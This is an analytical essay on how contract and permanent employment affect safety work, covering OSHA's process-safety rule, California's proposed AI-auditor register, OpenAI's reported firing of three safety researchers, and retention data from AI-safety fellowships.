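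The US process-safety rule, which OSHA introduced in 1992, covers plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. It gives separate duties to the plant and to any firm that does maintenance, renovation or specialist work on or near the hazardous process.

| Stage | The plant's duties | The contractor firm's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Before hiring | Obtain and assess the firm's safety record and programmes | – |
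| Before the work | Explain the known fire, explosion and toxic hazards, and the emergency plan | Train its workers, teach them the hazards and plan, and record that they understood the training |
| During the work | Control who enters process areas, check periodically that the firm is meeting its duties, and keep a log of contract workers' injuries there | Make sure its workers follow the plant's safety rules, and tell the plant about any hazard the work creates or uncovers |
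| After an accident involving the firm's work | Put a contract worker on the investigating team | – |

The rule addresses several of the problems with contracted work. A plant can't avoid knowing about its contractors' injuries by leaving them out of its own log, and it has to explain its hazards even if its lawyers would rather it didn't. The duty to report hazards that the work uncovers is especially useful because it makes an awkward conversation a legal requirement, so a contract engineer who tells the manager about the relief valve is only following the rule. But the rule doesn't specify what the engineer should do if the manager ignores the warning, and it doesn't guarantee that the engineer's contract will be renewed.

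The rule's effectiveness is hard to judge because nobody can count the explosions it prevented, and plants have changed in many other ways since 1992. It had applied for 13 years when an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in 2005. All of them were contract workers, and many had been in trailers that the company had placed too close to the unit. The disaster shows that a plant can have a full set of written duties to contractors and still put them in a very dangerous place, though it doesn't show that the rule is useless.

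California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a register of people and firms that audit AI systems. In its 2025 version, auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details, and anyone could then report misconduct by them. The agency would keep the reports and could share them with other state bodies. The register was due to open by January 2027, so as of December 2026 there is no evidence on how well it works.

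A register is a good idea for an occupation with no licence, because it could stop auditors from leaving a bad record behind when they change developers, as some locums do when they change agencies. But enrolling would not test an auditor's competence as an exam would. A developer could also file a complaint against an auditor just for an unwelcome report, which would make honest auditors more cautious about what they report. The register would be much more useful if the agency investigated complaints before other clients relied on them.

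### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. If permanent jobs protect dissent, safety researchers employed by an AI developer should be among the best protected people in the field. Both sides have given accounts of the firings.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. Investigators found that some of the Signal chats with him were set to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired all three.

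OpenAI says the three employees it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also said the three had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

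Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking anything. In their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they believe they stayed within the mandates of their jobs. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, so talking to outsiders was part of his work. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing a proposal with Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters.

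Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's account. She says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had received access for recruiting, had asked to have it removed nearly a year earlier, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have had another objection, but it hasn't said publicly what it was.

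Some evidence also favours OpenAI. All three researchers had openly criticised AI development while they worked there. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes Korbak as saying that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow AI development, so if the company had wanted to punish public criticism, it could have targeted hundreds of people. These three seem to have differed from the others in how closely they worked with outsiders or in how they handled information, but the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

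So the case is weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent, but better evidence that a permanent job gives little protection when employer and employee disagree about what happened. In California, as in most of the US, an employer can normally dismiss a permanent employee without giving a reason. Korbak says nothing was put in writing, which would make it hard for him to show that the reason OpenAI gave was false.

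SB 53 may not help much either. As safety researchers, the three were probably covered employees, whom the law protects when they raise concerns about catastrophic risk with managers or the state's attorney general. It doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they can safely report to. If OpenAI fired Korbak for telling METR too much, his best legal argument would probably be based on his complaints inside the company that METR wasn't getting enough access.

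METR had hired Greenblatt on contract to help with the investigation. OpenAI's investigators suspected him of the leak, but OpenAI couldn't fire him, and METR has since given him a job. He ended up better off than the permanent employees, like the contractor in the example who has other work available. But he has an unusually strong reputation, so his case doesn't show that contractors in general are safer.

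The dismissals may have done more damage to the people who stayed. Korbak said former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI was right about all three, because employees still don't know exactly what the three did wrong. The three asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and the company said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

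On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that the members also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and set a deadline of 13 November. They also wrote that, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees had warned executives that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The two employees did what a professional ethos requires, but their warning had no apparent effect.

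OpenAI went ahead with outside assessors in November, so the researchers' fear that it would use the firings as an excuse to end such work has not come true so far. But the terms limit what employees can achieve by talking to the assessors. thezvi quotes Apollo Research explaining that it can't publish anything based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An employee who tells Apollo about a hazard therefore still relies on OpenAI's cooperation or on Apollo finding the hazard some other way.

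## Retention and continuity of knowledge

When Ryan Greenblatt moved to METR, Redwood Research lost its chief scientist, but he stayed in AI safety research. A contracted worker can likewise change organisations every six months for twenty years and stay in the same line of work.

If a professional ethos comes from the occupation, staying in the field sustains it. Staying with an employer matters because people need time to learn a particular system before they can see what is wrong with it. The engineer at the chemical plant noticed the undersized relief valve in the fourth month. On a three-month contract, the same engineer would have left before noticing it, and a successor would have started learning the plant from the beginning.

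### Time lost to learning

Suppose a newcomer takes two months to learn a system and does nothing useful until then. A worker on a six-month contract loses a third of that time to learning, while someone who stays for four years loses about 4%. Two months is probably too long for rating a chatbot's answers and too short for work at a chemical plant.

The gap shrinks a good deal if the same contractor keeps coming back. If catching up after each absence takes half a month, four years of work look like this:

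| Who does the work | Months spent learning | Share of the four years |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent employee | 2 | 4% |
| One contractor on eight six-month contracts | 5.5 | 11% |
| Four permanent employees who each leave after a year | 8 | 17% |
| Eight contractors on one six-month contract each | 16 | 33% |

A returning contractor therefore loses less time than a series of permanent employees who don't stay. To match the employee who stays for four years, the returning contractor would have to work about 8% faster, and the eight strangers about 44% faster. Some specialists may be that fast. The returning contractor loses the advantage if the organisation rebuilds the system in the meantime and catching up takes the full two months again.

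Permanent colleagues also spend time on newcomers. *Understanding Nonstandard Work Arrangements* (George and Chattopadhyay, 2017) reviews research in which temporary co-workers' lack of training added to permanent employees' workload. If a colleague spends a quarter of their time helping each newcomer for the first two months, eight contractors take up another four months of the team's time, compared with half a month for the one employee.

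George and Chattopadhyay also cite evidence that temporary workers have trouble learning from colleagues and passing on what they know. An organisation can pay for a proper handover, but most clients will be tempted to skip it because two weeks of writing notes leaves only three and a half useful months in a six-month contract.

This calculation is a little unfair to newcomers because it assigns no value to what they do while learning. If Vaughan was right that people at NASA and Thiokol had come to see O-ring damage as normal, newcomers may be most likely to ask an awkward question in their first two months.

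### Permanent staff who work beside contractors

Contractors could also affect continuity by making permanent employees want to leave. The engineers in Pearce's study trusted their organisation less when they worked beside contractors, and George's *External Solutions and Internal Problems* found something similar among 256 permanent workers at three organisations. George expected these workers to see outside hiring as a sign that the organisation wasn't committed to them, and to become less committed in return.

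Permanent workers' attitudes were worse where organisations used more outside labour or had used it for longer. This was true of trust, commitment and the psychological contract, the unwritten understanding of what a worker and an employer owe each other. The link was weaker among people with more supervisory duties, who may have felt more valued or had more say over what the contractors did.

George had expected job security to soften the effect too, but workers with high job security reacted more negatively. Perhaps they saw outside hiring as a breach of their bargain with the employer, while insecure workers had never expected much. Telling workers that contractors won't replace them may therefore reassure them less than a manager hopes.

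Three organisations are a small sample, but *Differences Among Nonstandard Workers and Perceived Job Security and Work Attitudes* uses a 2004 British survey that matched employees with their employers across many industries. It also found that permanent staff were less loyal and less satisfied where employers used temporary workers. The paper argues that temporary workers have this effect by making permanent staff feel less secure. This is consistent with George's result if the people with the most security feel its loss most. But poor management could explain both the use of temporary workers and the unhappiness of permanent staff, as it may have done in hospitals with many agency nurses.

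There is less evidence about whether people actually leave. *Happy together?* (Davis-Blake, Broschak and George, 2003) studied workplaces where permanent employees did the same jobs as temporary or contract workers. Mixing the two groups worsened relations between managers and employees, and made permanent employees less loyal and more interested in leaving and in joining a union. Interest in leaving is weak evidence about departures, since many people think about quitting for years without doing it. The effects also depended on whether the nonpermanent workers were temporary or contract workers, and on the permanent employees' pay and responsibilities, so they may not apply to well-paid safety researchers.

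If permanent staff leave, the organisation will need more contractors to cover for them, which could drive out more permanent staff. Such a cycle would help explain why health services that rely heavily on locums are unstable, though bad management could also start the cycle.

How permanent staff respond to flexible work seems to depend on how the organisation uses it. *Mixing standard work and nonstandard deals* (Broschak and Davis-Blake, 2006) examined how the mix of work arrangements in a group affects relationships and willingness to help. According to George and Chattopadhyay's review, the study found that permanent staff responded well when firms offered part-time posts to keep valued employees. The review also describes a later study, which found that permanent workers saw outsiders as helpers rather than rivals if they believed the outsiders couldn't move up.

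That last finding complicates the obvious way to keep a good contractor's knowledge, which is to offer them a permanent job. Once contractors can get such jobs, they become competitors for promotion. Excluding them from permanent jobs may make the team friendlier but also cause it to lose more knowledge every six months.

### Where AI safety fellows go

Many people enter AI safety through short fellowships. MATS, an independent programme, places about 120 fellows at a time with mentors for 12 weeks, and some stay for a funded extension. The Anthropic Fellows Program lasts four months. Fellows are closer to trainees than to contractors with a job to finish, but they too come for a fixed period and then have to find another position.

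Most counts of what fellows do after a programme come from the programmes themselves. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024 and later reported on the scholars in its spring 2024 extension. Anthropic publishes a few figures about its own fellows. The main outside count is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which uses LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships.

| Group | Counted by | Number counted | Where they went |
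|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, winter 2021–22 to summer 2023 | MATS | 72 people (46% of alumni) | 49% employed or interning in AI alignment or control; 29% doing independent alignment research; 1.4% working on AI capabilities |
| MATS extension scholars, 2024 | MATS | – | 61% working full-time on AI safety within five months; 17% still without a job in December |
| Nine fellowships, including MATS | Clay | 647 profiles | About 80% still in AI safety |
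| Anthropic fellows since early 2025 | Anthropic | More than 200 fellows in the programme | Over 35% of past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |

The 2024 alumni survey had a response rate of 46%, which leaves a lot of room for error. If none of the non-respondents were still working on alignment, the true share would be about 36% instead of 78%, and if all of them were, it would be about 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are probably less willing to answer a survey about it.

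The newer survey has a bigger problem of this kind. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni answered, and MATS gives no response rate. MATS counted 446 fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 programme, so roughly a quarter may have taken part. In a May 2026 analysis of how it selects fellows, MATS treats the answers as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to reply. The written summary of that analysis puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50–80% or more, but the figures for individual cohorts run from 83% to 100%, and MATS does not explain the difference.

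MATS also advertises that 80% of its alumni work in the field. In one advertisement, MATS applied that figure to people who had graduated before 2025. MATS's *Launch your career in AI alignment & security* (2026) applies it to alumni in general and doesn't explain how MATS counted them or how many it couldn't trace. Because MATS uses the same round number for different groups, the figure looks more like a rough estimate than a measurement.

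Clay's similar figure supports it only weakly. Clay had no formal definition of working in AI safety, relied partly on AI tools to extract the data, and calls the result "directional". Someone who left for another industry may also have dropped the fellowship from their profile. In the same data, 11% of fellows went on to another fellowship, so some of those who stayed in the field had moved from one temporary position to another.

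Selection effects also matter here. MATS's summer 2026 programme had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. Those selected are unusually able and already want to work on AI safety, so many would have stayed in the field without the fellowship. The retention figures are therefore poor evidence that twelve weeks can give someone a lasting commitment, but better evidence that a short-term worker can have one, wherever that commitment came from.

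The independent researchers are the clearest case of people staying in the field without an employer. Among the extension scholars, 33% were doing independent research and only 6% worked at technical safety organisations. Most of the scholars had wanted to join a leading AI developer, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The independent researchers may have worked alone more for lack of other options than by preference.

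One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and doubted they would be as committed without the people they had met. Of the respondents, 82% called their fellow scholars the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value. This roughly fits Goode's theory, which would predict that colleagues outside any one employer help keep people in the work.

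Anthropic's 35% figure measures how many fellows stayed at Anthropic, which depends on whom Anthropic wanted to hire as much as on who wanted to stay. The early cohorts were also small, with the first planned for 10 to 15 people. Fellows who join permanently bring four months of learning with them, so the fellowship also works as a long trial period. Anthropic says it has supported "many more" in moving to safety work elsewhere, but it doesn't give a number.

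Fellows can leave their results behind in published papers. Anthropic says over 65% of its fellows have published work from the fellowship. A paper preserves a finding quite well, but it rarely records which part of the code breaks or what the researcher tried first and abandoned. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and its recommendations included giving trainees access to production codebases, the code that organisations run. So a fellow who knows the research well may still need those two months after joining a team.

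### How long permanent staff stay

The comparison between a six-month contract and a four-year job assumes that the permanent employee stays for four years, which can be optimistic at AI developers.

In June 2026, Meta hired the three founders of Virtue AI, a security startup, and other members of its team. *Meta poaches top talent from Virtue AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that the founders would help stress-test and improve Meta's safety protocols. On 2 October, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor, reported that Meta was letting the group go after four months. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, attributed the decision to clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned".

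This is only Meta's account, and we can't conclude from it that the group did poor work or that Meta objected to something they found. People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* notes that the terms of the arrangement were never public, so these may not have been ordinary permanent jobs.

Still, if the team took two months to learn Meta's systems, it had only two of its four months left to use that knowledge, compared with four under a six-month contract. The team already had plenty of experience in the field from working with Anthropic, OpenAI and the American standards body NIST. They left Meta anyway, and that experience will still be useful if they go back to serving several clients. Hiring a vendor's founders can also deprive the vendor's other clients of people who already know their systems.

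Larger cuts can also threaten continuity. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, reports that Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60%, then cancelled a second wave of layoffs when its AI agents did less than it had hoped. Even a cancelled plan gives people a reason to look for other jobs, and those who can find them fastest may be the people a safety team most needs.

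Whether a team retains a piece of knowledge after such a cut depends on how many members had it. If a team of ten loses six members at random and only one person knew why a safety limit was set where it was, the team has a 60% chance of losing the explanation. The chance falls to 33% if two people knew, and to 17% if three did. These odds are the same for employees and contractors. But when a contractor's leaving date is known, the team at least has a reason to ask before then, whereas Meta's permanent employees might have had very little warning.
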